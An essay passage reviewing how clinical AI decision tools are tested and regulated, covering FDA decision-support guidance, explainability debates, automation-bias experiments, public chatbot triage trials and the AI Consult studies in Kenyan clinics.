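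The calculation works only if p is a real probability. Di Palma and colleagues note that a score of 0.82 is not necessarily an 82% chance, since a probability needs a defined outcome, a time horizon, a reference population and evidence that predictions match what happens. The calculation also leaves out how certain the estimate is and uses fixed values for benefit and harm, though both may change as the illness does.

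Clinics sometimes need one cut-off for all patients, such as when software selects which records a nurse should look at. Patients as a group can help set it, but no value will suit all of them. A clinic can use a low cut-off for starting a conversation and let each patient decide about the referral. None of this requires anyone to see inside the model, because the cut-off is applied to the forecast after the model has made it.

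### How many people or cases a test needs

Usability testing still works for the parts of an AI tool that users see, such as the layout of a report and the wording around a number. It works with small groups because a serious flaw in a screen affects many people. If a flaw affects a proportion p of users, each tester has a chance of 1 − p of not running into it. The chance that at least one of n testers will run into it is:

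1 − (1 − p)^n

If a flaw affects 31% of users, the chance that at least one of five testers will encounter it is 1 − 0.69^5, or about 84%. A team can therefore test with five people, fix the flaws they find and test again.

Errors in a model's output may be much rarer. If an error occurs once in 1,000 cases, the chance of seeing it in 50 sessions is 1 − 0.999^50, or about 5%. To have a 95% chance of seeing it at least once, a team needs about 3,000 cases. At two minutes each, checking them would take 100 hours, which is more than volunteers should have to do and far more than a usability study allows.

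Even 3,000 cases is an optimistic estimate, because the formula assumes that reviewers recognise every error they see. A patient who can't find a button knows something is wrong, but one who reads a plausible wrong answer may not. If reviewers recognise only half of the errors, they need about 6,000 cases.

Patients and clinicians can reduce the number of test cases needed by suggesting where to look for errors. Suppose the error that affects one case in 1,000 occurs only among people with both a knee and a hip problem, who make up 2% of patients. Within that group it affects one case in 20, so testing 59 of their cases gives a 95% chance of finding it. A physiotherapist might suggest that group in a workshop. This kind of involvement could improve safety more than another round of comments on the interface, though I know of no trial that has compared the two.

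Testing takes more work if a chatbot can answer the same question in several ways. The team has to ask the question repeatedly, because a good first answer is weaker evidence than it would be for a leaflet. After an update, the earlier results no longer describe the tool that people are using. Developers can rerun a fixed set of test cases after each update, adding new ones so that they don't end up fitting the model to the set.

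### Pilot tests and monitoring

A pilot test with outsiders is still necessary, and an AI tool gives researchers more to observe in it. A framework by Di Palma and colleagues lists what an AI-assisted decision needs if it is to remain shared between patient and clinician. They drew it from 21 sources, including reviews, studies, laws and professional guidance, and kept only requirements that someone could observe during care. Applied to the knee tool, it suggests these checks:

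| Requirement | What a pilot could check |
|---|---|
| Disclose what the AI did | Whether patients can say what the forecast added to the surgeon's advice |
| Verify the output independently and let people challenge it | Whether the surgeon compared the inputs with the record and the examination |
| Ask patients directly what they prefer | Whether the choice reflected goals that the patient had stated |
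| Connect uncertainty to a plan | Whether patients know when to reconsider, and what should prompt it |
| Assign responsibility | Whether patients know whom to contact about the forecast |

The framework is a proposal, and nobody has yet tested whether meeting its requirements improves decisions. One author did the coding, and the team did not keep a complete record of the sources it considered. Still, the checks cover things that satisfaction scores miss, and they can be used on a tool whose reasoning is hidden.

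Di Palma and colleagues also want organisations to keep monitoring tools after the pilot, including how often clinicians override them and whether some groups receive less usable information. Monitoring matters more for tools that change. The FDA is considering how to regulate devices that use generative AI, and is asking whether to accept more uncertainty before release and rely more on monitoring afterwards, according to a law firm's summary (Crowell, *FDA Seeks Input for Regulating GenAI-Powered Medical Devices*, 2026). If it does, patients who use a tool in its first months will in effect be helping to test it, and developers will need to give them a way to report problems.

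That proposal is at an early stage. FDA's *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* presents the August 2026 discussion paper as a request for comments, not draft guidance. *GenAI*, from RAPS, a society for regulatory professionals, reports more than 500 comments with widely varying advice. MedTech Dive reports that no medical device on the market yet uses generative AI in a regulated way.

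### Does it matter that the reasoning is hidden?

Defenders of opaque tools point out that doctors often use treatments they can't explain. They prescribed aspirin for pain for nearly a century without knowing how it worked, and they still aren't sure why lithium stabilises mood. Convincing explanations have also done harm. Surgeons preferred radical mastectomy because they thought that removing more tissue would stop breast cancer from coming back, and clinical trials later showed that this was wrong. On this view, a hospital that chooses a less accurate model because people can understand how it works will get more forecasts wrong, and some patients will be worse off.

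*In humble defence of unexplainable black box prediction models* adds that explanations can mislead because people tend to read them as causal. If the knee tool listed smoking as the main reason for a low forecast, a patient might conclude that quitting would raise her chances. But the forecast reflects only that smokers did worse, which may be partly because of other differences between smokers and non-smokers. The article recommends basing trust on thorough validation and studies of how a model affects shared decisions.

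The comparison with drugs is weaker than it looks, because aspirin trials measured what happened to people who took the drug, whereas validation measures only whether a tool's forecasts come true. Studies of what happens when patients act on those forecasts are therefore essential to the argument. The argument also applies only to tools that have passed such tests, and outsiders can't yet judge whether Joint Insights has.

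A common compromise is to add an explanation to an opaque model. Usually a second program uses the model's inputs and outputs to produce an approximate account of its decision, such as a heat map over an X-ray or a chart of the factors that raised or lowered a forecast. Ghassemi, Oakden-Rayner and Beam (2021), in *The false hope of current approaches to explainable artificial intelligence*, argue that these methods are unreliable for decisions about individual patients and recommend rigorous validation instead. Cynthia Rudin argues that an explanation that matched the model perfectly would make the model unnecessary, and that any other explanation must be wrong somewhere.

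Hatherley and colleagues accept that these explanations are approximate, but reply that human explanations are too, since experts' accounts of their judgements often differ from how they reached them. They cite experiments in which explanations helped people catch an AI's mistakes and others in which explanations increased over-reliance. They also recommend combining these explanations with what Mark Theunissen and Jacob Browning call institutional explanations, which cover why people should trust the company, what it did to avoid bias, and how it worked with users.

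A record of patient involvement can reasonably be part of the case for trusting an opaque tool if patients helped choose the outcome it predicts, the data or the test cases. If they chose only the wording and colours, the record gives no reason to believe the forecast, and it may make people trust the tool more than they should.

A tool's accuracy also doesn't settle which outcomes it should be accurate about. McDougall (2019), in *Computer knows best?*, objects to systems that rank treatments by a single goal such as survival, because patients may have other goals. She calls for tools that can take different values into account. Birch and colleagues (2022), in *Clinical decisions using AI must consider patient values*, similarly argue that the cut-off behind a yes-or-no output reflects someone's view of which errors are worse.

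Both objections are to tools making recommendations, and they would apply equally to a transparent tool. The Oxford Knee Score cut-offs were easy to understand but still set one threshold for everybody. An opaque tool could largely meet both objections by forecasting several outcomes and letting the patient choose the cut-off.

Bjerring and Busch (2021) argue in *Artificial Intelligence and Patient-Centered Decision-Making* that if an opaque system becomes more accurate than doctors, doctors will have a duty to rely on it but, because its reasoning is hidden, won't be able to tell patients the reasons for its advice. Patients would then be choosing without information they need to make an informed choice.

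The replies disagree about what consent involves. *On the practical, ethical, and legal necessity of clinical Artificial Intelligence explainability* presents arguments from both sides. One is that "informed consent has never required a mechanistic understanding of an intervention", only an understanding of its risks and benefits, and that AI should not be held to a higher standard than a drug leaflet. The other is that explaining a diagnosis respects patients' dignity and can help them accept it. *Informed consent and bioethical advances in clinical settings* treats explainability as essential to every medical procedure, because every procedure involves consent.

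The two sides seem to mean different things by "explanation". Patients can agree to a knee replacement without knowing how the implant bonds to bone, but most would want to know why the surgeon thinks it will help them. The surgeon can answer that "of 100 people with similar knees and health, 68 improved" without understanding the model, provided that the figure is well calibrated and the surgeon knows who those people were.

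Bjerring also co-wrote the 2026 defence of approximate explanations, which treats the black box as several problems that need different solutions. Three of them come from the philosopher Maya Krishnan. The first is whether a clinician is justified in accepting an output, which good validation can largely settle. The second is hidden bias, which developers can look for by testing the tool separately in different groups of patients, including groups that patients suggest.

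The third is disagreement between the clinician and the tool, which is harder to resolve because a list of the tool's inputs helps only in some cases. Suppose a surgeon expects a poor result and the tool forecasts 68%. If the surgeon knows that much of the pain comes from the patient's back, and back problems are not among the inputs, the surgeon has good reason to discount the forecast. If back problems are among the inputs, the surgeon can't tell whether the model gave them enough weight.

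Opacity seems to matter most when a decision goes against the patient. *Artificial intelligence and medical futility* discusses decisions to withdraw treatment that doctors no longer expect to work. A major cause of disputes over these decisions is a lack of openness about the reason, particularly whether it is futility or rationing. The article considers whether more accurate predictions could make up for opacity. They could mean fewer wrong decisions, but a family still couldn't challenge reasons that nobody can state. The same would be true of a patient refused a knee operation because of an opaque score. But a reliable forecast and an honest account of its limits may be enough for a patient choosing between two available options.

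### The US rule on reviewing the basis of advice

The US exemption for decision support software has four conditions. The software must not analyse medical images or signals, must work from medical information such as test results or guidelines, must support a health professional's decision, and must let that professional independently review the basis for its recommendations. The FDA updated its interpretation of these conditions on 6 January 2026 and reissued the guidance with a minor correction on 29 January.

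For the fourth condition, the FDA recommends that developers identify the intended users and patients, list the inputs, and describe in plain language how they built and validated the algorithm. The output should also flag missing or unexpected data for the patient. These recommendations apply however complex the software is and whether or not it is proprietary. They do not require clinicians to be able to trace the calculation, so a model can be opaque in the sense used here and still qualify. An FDA official confirmed at a town hall in March that software using a language model may meet the condition (transcript, FDA, *Clinical Decision Support Software, Final Guidance*, 2026).

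One of the guidance's examples comes close to describing what an opaque tool would have to disclose. The software reads a patient's record, including the latest mammogram report, and lists follow-up options. Its makers trained it on 100,000 cases from ten sites and give doctors a summary of its performance. It still fails the fourth condition, for three reasons:

- Doctors don't know which facts from the record and the report it considers.
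- They have no details of the data, such as the patients' ethnicity or breast density, or whether the makers validated the software on separate cases.
- They can't see which key variables influenced the recommendation.

A company could fix the first two by publishing more. Fixing the third usually requires either a simpler model or the kind of approximate explanation that Ghassemi and colleagues distrust.

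The update also relaxed the policy for software that gives a single answer, such as one risk score. The FDA doesn't intend to enforce its device rules against such software if only one answer is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other conditions. One example is software that estimates the risk of death and complications after a lung transplant for a clinician to review. It is meant to support shared decision making.

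A surgeon-only version of the knee forecast might also qualify for the exemption, but its maker would have to give surgeons enough detail about its data and validation. The existing tool also gives its report to patients, whom the exemption doesn't cover. The rules could therefore give developers a reason to keep patients from using a tool directly, although the FDA says it supports wider patient access to software.

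Under the guidance, software for critical, time-sensitive decisions also can't meet the fourth condition, because clinicians are unlikely to have time to review the basis for its recommendations. The FDA links this to automation bias, or over-reliance on the software, which it expects to increase when people have to act quickly. Knee surgery is not urgent in this sense, but a surgeon with a full clinic may have little more time to question a forecast than a doctor in an emergency.

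The guidance adds that developers may need usability testing to check whether their software meets the fourth condition. The official was asked at the town hall what evidence would be suitable, and said the FDA had no specific recommendations but might ask for such information if it had doubts about a product. A developer can therefore conclude, without watching any surgeon do it, that surgeons are able to review the basis of a forecast. A stricter test would give surgeons forecasts based on a wrong input, such as another patient's X-ray grade, and count how many surgeons notice.

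## Experiments with people using AI they cannot check

Several research teams have deliberately given clinicians wrong advice and counted how many followed it, which usability sessions rarely do. Another team has tested what members of the public do with a chatbot's medical advice.

### A biased model and its heat maps

An early experiment, *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients* (Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues, 2023), used a model that read chest X-rays. Between April 2022 and January 2023, 457 hospital physicians, nurse practitioners and physician assistants rated how likely pneumonia, heart failure and chronic lung disease were as causes of each patient's acute respiratory failure. They judged two cases without predictions, three with predictions from an ordinary model, and three with predictions from a deliberately biased model. One biased version predicted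 pneumonia for patients aged 80 or over. Half of the clinicians also saw a heat map showing which parts of the X-ray influenced each prediction.

Without AI, clinicians' accuracy was 73.0%. The ordinary model raised it by 2.9 percentage points, or 4.4 with the heat map. The biased model lowered it by 11.3 points, or 9.1 with the heat map. The 2.3-point difference between the biased model with and without the heat map could easily be due to chance (95% confidence interval −2.7 to 7.2).

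The heat maps contained a clue to the model's bias. *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations*, the university's own account by Malcom and Smith, reports that they highlighted irrelevant features, such as low bone density in patients over 80. A clinician in a usability session might have truthfully said that the heat map was easy to read without concluding that the model was relying on bones when it should have been relying on lungs. The accuracy figures suggest that few clinicians reached that conclusion.

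These figures also show how much bias would cancel out the benefit. If the model is biased for a share q of patients and ordinary for the rest, the average change in accuracy without heat maps is:

2.9 × (1 − q) − 11.3 × q

This reaches zero when q is 2.9 / 14.2, or about 20%. With heat maps the break-even point is about 33%, but the estimates are too imprecise to draw conclusions from the difference. If a hospital's q is below the break-even point, its diagnoses would improve on average but get worse for the patients for whom the model is biased, such as everyone over 80.

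### Wrong advice from trusted systems

Experience only partly protects clinicians from being misled by wrong AI suggestions. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning, describes a study in which Dratsch and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to grade 50 mammograms with suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to establish trust. Of the next 40, 12 were wrong. Wrong suggestions reduced the share of mammograms graded correctly from 79.7% to 19.8% among the least experienced radiologists and from 82.3% to 45.5% among the most experienced. A usability session that demonstrates a tool on well-chosen examples may build trust in the same way as those first ten suggestions.

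Flawed advice from a language model also worsens the diagnostic reasoning of physicians trained in AI. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a trial in Pakistan in the summer of 2025 in which 44 physicians diagnosed six written cases. All had completed a 20-hour course on AI that covered how to evaluate its output critically. They could consult recommendations from GPT-4o, and NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong* reports that about 70% did. Half of the physicians received sound recommendations and scored 84.9% for diagnostic reasoning. The others received recommendations with serious errors in three of the six cases and scored 73.3%, an adjusted difference of 14 points (interval 8.3 to 19.7). If the errors lowered scores only in those three cases, the loss in them was about 28 points.

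*Factors influencing the effectiveness of artificial intelligence-assisted decision-making in medicine*, a scoping review, found that wrong AI advice lowered clinicians' performance in nine of the ten studies that examined it. It is harder to say how often clinicians follow wrong advice, because researchers calculate the rate from different sets of cases. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), medical experts estimated the share of tumour cells in tissue samples. Wrong AI advice overturned a correct judgement in 38 of 560 assessments, about 7%, but the 560 include those in which the AI was right or the expert was already wrong.

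People sometimes agree with wrong AI advice because the case is difficult and they would have made the same mistake without it. Cusacovich, Pinilla and Garcia Castro (2026), in *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations*, accounted for this. Thirteen Spanish family doctors held 260 spoken consultations with simulated patients. In some, a GPT-4o-based assistant suggested diagnoses on screen, and in the others it ran in the background where the doctors couldn't see it. When its suggestion was wrong, doctors who could see it gave the same wrong diagnosis 55.8% of the time, compared with 38.8% for doctors who couldn't. The 17-point gap is a better estimate of over-reliance than the 55.8%, but with so few cases it was not statistically significant.

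| Experiment | Accuracy without AI | Accuracy with AI | With wrong AI advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hospital clinicians, respiratory failure | 73.0% | 75.9% | 61.7% |
| Radiologists, mammograms | No figure given | 79.7% to 82.3%, by experience | 19.8% to 45.5%, by experience |
| AI-trained physicians, written cases | No such group | 84.9% | 73.3%, with half the advice wrong |
| Family doctors, simulated consultations | 62.3% | 74.6%, right and wrong advice together | Same wrong diagnosis in 55.8%, against 38.8% unseen |
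| Dermatology physicians, exam questions | 70.8% | 82.6%, right and wrong advice together | Kept 64.6% of their correct answers |

The losses in the last column show how clinicians respond when an error reaches them. They don't predict what would happen in a clinic, because these error rates are far higher than a company would knowingly allow in a tool it released.

### Citations

The dermatology experiment in the last row comes closest to testing the FDA's idea that a professional can review the basis for a recommendation. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (Chanda, Wies and colleagues, 2026), 46 physicians from 21 countries answered 16 questions each. After committing to an answer, they saw the answer from CORA, a language model system that searches guidelines, textbooks and case reports and cites what it finds. They had to read each source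 and rate whether it supported CORA's answer before they could finish. Few clinicians will check a tool's sources this carefully at work.

This helped considerably on average. Physicians corrected 110 wrong answers and changed 23 right ones to wrong ones, and 37 of the 46 physicians improved. The citations were also informative. CORA was right 92.9% of the time when physicians judged that at least one source supported its answer and 65.8% of the time when they judged that none did.

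In 48 decisions, the physician had started with the right answer and CORA was wrong. Physicians kept their own answer in 23 of 25 of these decisions when no source seemed to support CORA, but in only 8 of 23 when one did. These numbers are small, and the supportive citations were not assigned at random, so physicians who were already wavering may have read a source more generously. Still, the physicians did what the FDA's rule is meant to encourage, and it made them more confident in some wrong answers because the basis looked sound.

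Clinicians can also err by rejecting good advice. In the CORA study, physicians who started with a wrong answer switched to CORA's correct one only 64.3% of the time. *AI Consilium* (2026) summarises trials in which GPT-4 did well by itself but did not significantly improve physicians' diagnostic reasoning. It also describes a 2026 trial in which physicians did better with AI than without it, but not clearly better than the AI alone. Reducing over-reliance by making clinicians suspicious of all AI advice would lose the benefit of good advice, so researchers need to measure both how often clinicians accept wrong advice and how often they reject correct advice.

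### Explanations, confidence displays and training

Many experiments can't show whether explanations reduce over-reliance, because all of the advice in them is correct. Anything that persuades clinicians to accept such advice will improve their accuracy. *Explainable AI decision support improves accuracy during telehealth strep throat screening* acknowledges this limit.

Even with this advantage, explanations don't always help. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* describes a study of 35 neurosurgeons reading 25 brain scans. Seeing the AI's prediction raised their accuracy from 82.5% to 87.7%. Adding an explanation brought it to 88.5%, which was not a significant further gain. *AI Consilium* cites a study by Umerenkov and colleagues in which explanations increased physicians' agreement with the diagnoses they saw, even though the explanations contained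 errors.

Some evidence points the other way. *Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare*, a scoping review, cites a study that varied whether the AI's advice was correct. Clinicians who were given explanations were better overall at accepting correct advice and rejecting incorrect advice. But the review also lists this study among three in which reliance on the AI was sometimes linked to over-reliance or similar biases.

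In *Explainability and AI Confidence in Clinical Decision Support Systems*, Rezaeian, Bayrak and Asan (2025) tested the effects of showing AI confidence scores to 28 health professionals making breast cancer decisions. High scores raised trust but led to over-reliance and less accurate diagnoses, while low scores made people slower and more cautious.

A more recent trial, *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, had a better result with a different kind of rating. Seventy-two physicians with AI training judged six cases using advice from ChatGPT-5.1, which contained deliberate errors in three of the cases. Half of the physicians also saw the model's accuracy on a benchmark and a rating for each case, shown with a coloured traffic light. The rating was the average verdict of three language models from different families. Physicians who saw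 this information scored 7.6 points higher (interval 1.4 to 13.9).

I find this the most promising remedy so far, because the warning comes from outside the model that made the mistake. But the researchers inserted the errors themselves, which probably made them easier for other models to spot. If several models shared a mistaken belief, the light would be green despite the error. In both this trial and the Pakistani one, physicians in both groups had taken AI training, so neither trial can show how much the training helped, though the Pakistani trial does show that it wasn't enough.

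In *Stuck on Suggestions*, experts gave up correct judgements about as often under time pressure as without it, but their estimates were further from the truth under pressure. Physicians in *Doctors vs. Algorithms* struggled to learn from evidence that contradicted an AI's suggestions, so clinicians may not learn from their mistakes. The participants had less to go on than they would in practice, where they know a patient's history, and they probably assumed that the system had already passed its tests. A one-hour session with a prototype can't show the effect of time pressure or this difficulty in learning.

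### Members of the public with chatbots

Patients who consult a chatbot at home do so without a clinician. In *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026) tested how well this works in a preregistered study of 1,298 UK adults.

Three doctors wrote ten everyday scenarios, such as a sudden severe headache, and agreed on the right response for each, from self-care to calling an ambulance. Four other doctors listed the conditions that might be relevant. The researchers then randomly assigned participants to use GPT-4o, Llama 3, Command R+ (a model that searches the internet), or any source they would normally use at home. Most people in the last group used a search engine or a trusted website such as the National Health Service's. Each group gave 600 answers. The researchers also gave the scenarios directly to the models.

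| Who answered | Named a relevant condition | Chose the right level of care |
|---|---|---|
| Models alone | 94.9% | 56.3% |
| People using the models | Under 34.5% | Under 44.2% |
| People using their usual sources | About 47% | No significant difference from people using the models |
| Simulated users with the models | 60.7% | 57.3% |

The odds of naming a relevant condition were 1.76 times as high in the control group as among people using the models (interval 1.45 to 2.13). If a third of the people using models succeeded, their odds were 0.5, so the control group's odds were 0.88, which converts to a success rate of about 47%. People in all the groups tended to underestimate how urgent the situation was.

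The models mentioned a relevant condition in only 66% to 73% of conversations, partly because users didn't tell them enough. In 16 of the 30 transcripts that Bean and colleagues read closely, the user's first message left out important details. Users also overlooked correct suggestions. The models offered an average of 2.21 possible conditions per conversation, about a third of them correct, and users' final lists were hardly more accurate.

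The models were also inconsistent. Two users described the symptoms of a subarachnoid haemorrhage, a dangerous bleed around the brain, in very similar messages. One got the correct advice to seek emergency care and the other was told to lie down in a dark room. "Very, very small words make very big differences," Bean says in The New York Times' *Health advice from AI Chatbots is frequently wrong, study shows* (2026).

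Neither of these users could have reported the problem, because each saw only one answer and it was fluent. After three small pilot studies, the team had reworded the instructions and addressed the scenarios to "you". This usability work made the task clearer, but people with chatbots still did no better than people with search engines.

### Simulated users

Testing with people is slow, so developers have begun to replace them with language models that simulate users. Bean and colleagues also did this, telling GPT-4o to act as a patient with no medical knowledge and consult each of the three models ten times per scenario.

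The simulated patients did better than the real ones, as the table shows, and their results varied much less. In 26 of the 30 combinations of model and scenario, either all ten simulated patients chose the right level of care or none did. Their results were also a poor guide to which scenarios real people would find hard. Where simulated patients did 10 points better at choosing the level of care, real users did only about 2 to 3 points better, and the two groups' results for naming conditions were unrelated.

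Studies outside medicine report similar problems with simulated users. In *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (2026), 451 people and 31 language-model simulators worked through the same tasks with AI agents. The simulators were too cooperative, showed little frustration or ambiguity, and gave more positive feedback than people did, which made the agents look more successful than they were. *Synthetic Users, Real Differences* (2026) compares simulated users with 1,000 real conversations and also warns that simulation can give overly optimistic results. The same caution applies to the Spanish consultations, in which GPT-4o played all the patients. A real patient might have forgotten a symptom or answered a different question from the one the doctor asked.

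### Newer models

Bean and colleagues collected their data between August and October 2024. All three models they tested are now well out of date, and nobody seems to have rerun the trial with newer ones. Current models would almost certainly do better on the scenarios alone, but the tested models already named a relevant condition 95% of the time and users didn't benefit. Bean and colleagues say it is unclear whether better models would narrow the gap or widen it.

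Most of the newer evidence leaves out part of what the trial measured. *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure* (2026) tests six models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, without any users, and finds that their results on judging urgency depend on how the question is asked. *SymptomAI* (2026) describes a study that randomly assigned 13,917 Fitbit app users to one of five kinds of symptom chat. Clinicians judged the models' diagnoses, not what the users went on to do.

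*How Safe Is ChatGPT Health Advice?* (2026) uses 15,555 real health conversations from four countries in the Global South. The share of high-risk answers rose with each model from GPT-3.5 to GPT-5.1 in all four countries, then fell with GPT-5.2 in India and Nigeria. People may bring harder questions to newer models, so the rise doesn't prove that the models got worse, but it does make it unsafe to assume that newer models have solved the problem.

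Improving how a chatbot converses may help more than improving its underlying model. Users leave out important details, and a chatbot could ask for them, as a doctor would. *A prospective randomized study of patient-centered AI for clinical visit preparation* (Tan, Thompson and colleagues, 2026) compared two chatbots in the Google Health app that used the same language model. One was a plain chatbot, and the other gathered the patient's history and helped them draw up questions for an appointment. Among 802 US adults, the guided version's responses fitted the patient's health context in 98.9% of conversations, compared with 90.4% for the plain version. Clinicians who didn't know which version they were rating also preferred the guided version overall. The researchers work for Google, and the patients were preparing to see a clinician who could correct mistakes, which is an easier test than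 deciding alone whether to call an ambulance.

### Advice with an AI label

Patients say they want to know when AI is involved in their care, but telling them can lower their opinion of the doctor. In *Public Perception of Physicians Who Use Artificial Intelligence*, 1,276 adults rated a physician as less competent, trustworthy and empathic if the description mentioned AI. Their willingness to book an appointment averaged 3.61 points when AI was not mentioned, 3.32 when the physician used it for administration, and 3.15 when the physician used it for treatment.

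Responses did not differ significantly between the three uses of AI in the experiment (administration, diagnosis and treatment), even though a wrong treatment suggestion can hurt a patient far more than a scheduling error. People seem to have reacted to the AI label itself. This distrust may put patients off a sound tool, and it gives doctors a reason not to mention AI, but it doesn't help anybody recognise a bad answer. It also doesn't always last through a conversation with an AI. One participant in Bean's trial explained a decision by saying that "the AI seemed pretty confident".

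### Explanations for people who are not experts

Researchers have more often studied whether explanations satisfy patients than whether explanations protect them. In *Examining the effect of explanation on satisfaction and trust*, 80 students played patients whom a simulated AI first misdiagnosed with irritable bowel syndrome and later correctly diagnosed with coeliac disease. The system corrected its own mistake, so the students never had to catch it. In the most rigorous study in the neurosurgeons' review, 118 participants without medical expertise reported more understanding, trust and satisfaction with counterfactual explanations, which show how an image would have to differ for the model to change its answer.

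The clearest evidence that confidence can rise without accuracy comes from an experiment with visual puzzles. Cohen, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making*, asked 27 people to find the missing piece of a pattern. Participants answered alone, then saw the AI's answer, then saw an explanation, and could change their answer each time. Accuracy rose from 37.0% to 49.8% after they saw the AI's answer and stayed about the same (48.8%) after the explanation. Confidence barely changed when they saw the answer but rose when they saw the explanation.

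Explanations did help in another experiment, in which 80 people answered logic questions from the US law school entrance exam with an AI that was right on six questions out of ten. People who saw only the AI's answer scored 48.5%. People who also saw a written explanation by a language model scored 72.5%, better than the AI alone. They also corrected 47.5% of its wrong answers, compared with 27.5% for people without the explanation.

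I suspect the difference is whether the reader can test the explanation. A careful reader can find the faulty step in a logical argument because everything needed to judge it is on the page. With a knee forecast, a patient could read that her age and X-ray grade lowered the figure but couldn't tell whether they lowered it by the right amount. A chatbot's advice about a headache falls somewhere in between, because the patient can follow every sentence without knowing which symptom is missing. Even in the logic experiment, people failed to correct more than half of the AI's mistakes.

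### Users' approval as evidence of safety

Involving users in the design doesn't remove this gap. *Communicating Uncertainty in AI-Supported Nurse Scheduling* (2026) describes a prototype, co-designed with experts, that explains its suggestions for staff rotas. Users read and welcomed the explanations, and some linked them to greater trust. But they accepted about as many suggestions with explanations as without, and were no more confident in their decisions. The Spanish family doctors also rated their assistant highly for usefulness and satisfaction, in the same study that raised the possibility of over-reliance.

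People's ratings of an explanation sometimes match how much it helps them. In the logic experiment, the explanations that people rated as clearest also helped them most. In the visual puzzles, people rated a display of the AI's probabilities as clearer than the other formats, but it did not make them significantly more accurate. A developer who has only the ratings can't tell whether the format rated clearest also helps people.

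Developers could measure how often people catch an AI's mistakes by adding a few wrong outputs to an ordinary usability test. The wrong outputs should be rare and come after some correct ones, since people who expect a trick will look harder than they would at work. If a company showed 15 surgeons, the FDA's minimum for a usability test, a knee forecast based on another patient's X-ray grade, and all 15 noticed, the true share who would miss it could still be as high as 18%. At that rate, there is about a 5% chance that all 15 would notice, since (1 − 0.18)^15 ≈ 0.05. To be reasonably sure that fewer than 5% would miss it, the company would need 59 surgeons to all notice it.

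Patients can take part in such a test only for errors they can spot. A patient can notice that the report has her smoking status wrong or assumes she could take three months off work, but not that the model has overestimated her chance of improvement. Her approval is therefore good evidence about the wording and the questions but not about the forecast.

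## Studies of AI tools in routine care

In routine care, researchers have to count deaths and return visits or ask doctors to review records, because no errors have been planted for clinicians to find. One of the most detailed sets of studies is about AI Consult, a tool at Penda Health, a chain of 16 primary care clinics in and around Nairobi, Kenya.

### How clinicians' use changed AI Consult

Most of Penda's patients see a clinical officer, who has three years of training and a year's supervised internship. Officers type their notes into an electronic record. AI Consult sends the notes to OpenAI's GPT-4o, with instructions that include Kenyan guidelines, and returns comments on the officer's decisions.

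In the first version, released in February 2024, officers had to click a button to ask for comments. They did so in 4% of visits at first and 47% eight months later, according to *A Mixed-Methods Evaluation of Clinician Experiences and Adoption Patterns*, which warns that overconfident clinicians may not ask. The second version runs by itself, as Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues (2025) describe in *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care*. It shows a green tick for no concerns, a yellow bell for optional advice, and a red pop-up that the officer must acknowledge before going on. The officer can still leave the decision unchanged.

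Penda's clinical quality team wrote the specification and tested the tool with IT staff. Clinicians then tried it out, answered surveys and joined online discussions, and Penda staff watched them work at every clinic. This led to several changes:

| What Penda found | What it changed |
|---|---|
| Advice that came as the patient left for the pharmacy or laboratory was too late, because the officer had already explained the plan | The check runs as soon as the officer finishes a section of the notes |
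| Red alerts about gaps in the patient's history came too often | A more lenient threshold, though missing vital signs still bring a red alert |
| Acknowledging one red alert could set off another | Acknowledgements no longer start a new check |
| Officers waited in case an alert was on its way | A green tick |
| The tool asked for tests that the clinics didn't have | New instructions to the model |
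| Responses slowed down when many officers used the tool at once | Faster code, with an average response in under three seconds |

Testing before release missed the slow responses, which staff discovered only by watching officers with patients. Korom and colleagues describe no role for patients in the process, which they call co-design. It is closer to user-centred design, because the quality team seems to have kept control of the decisions.

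### Coaching and error rates

Penda randomly gave half of its officers access to the new version in January 2025. For the other half, the tool ran silently and recorded the alerts they would have seen. In the first month, officers with access left a red alert unresolved in 35% to 40% of visits, about the same share as officers without access.

Penda then appointed a high-performing colleague at each clinic to promote the tool, coached officers individually, and told them how they ranked against others on unresolved alerts. By the end of the study in April, the rate of unresolved alerts was 20% with the tool and 40% without it. The ranking could reward officers for following bad advice, because doing so can also clear a red alert.

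For the study, 108 doctors rated the records of 5,666 visits without knowing which officers had the tool. The error rates below are approximate, worked out from the relative reductions and numbers needed to treat that Korom and colleagues report for the period after coaching began:

| Type of error | Without the tool | With the tool | Relative reduction (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
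| History and examination | 28% | 19% | 32% (22% to 41%) |
| Tests | 35% | 31% | 10% (1% to 19%) |
| Diagnosis | 35% | 29% | 16% (7% to 24%) |
| Treatment | 57% | 49% | 13% (7% to 18%) |

In the first month, treatment errors were only 4% lower with the tool, and the difference could have been due to chance. The later improvement could have come from the coaching, the faster software or practice, and the study can't separate their effects. The doctors still found a treatment error in about a third of the visits where the tool's last treatment check was green.

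The doctors rating the visits saw only the notes, and officers with the tool wrote longer ones, so some of the improvement may reflect fuller notes rather than better care. Pairs of doctors rating the same visit agreed only modestly on whether there had been an error. OpenAI paid for the study, selected the doctors and took part in the analysis and reporting. All 36 officers who answered a survey about the tool said it improved their care, but 21 others with access didn't reply.

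Patients reported little difference. Eight days after the visit, 3.8% of those seen with the tool and 4.3% of those seen without it said they weren't feeling better, though only about 40% of patients answered the follow-up call. One infant in the group seen with the tool died. AI Consult had issued several red alerts recommending oxygen, but red alerts did not yet appear reliably on officers' screens, and it is unclear whether the officer saw them.

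### The randomised trial of AI Consult

A trial designed to measure patient outcomes began four days after that study ended. In *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 103 clinical officers to work with or without the tool and followed their patients for 14 days. Treatment failed for 102 of 4,693 patients (2.2%) whose clinical officer had the tool and 94 of 4,654 (2.0%) whose clinical officer did not. Failure included coming back with the same symptoms, needing emergency care, and harm from a missed diagnosis or wrong prescription.

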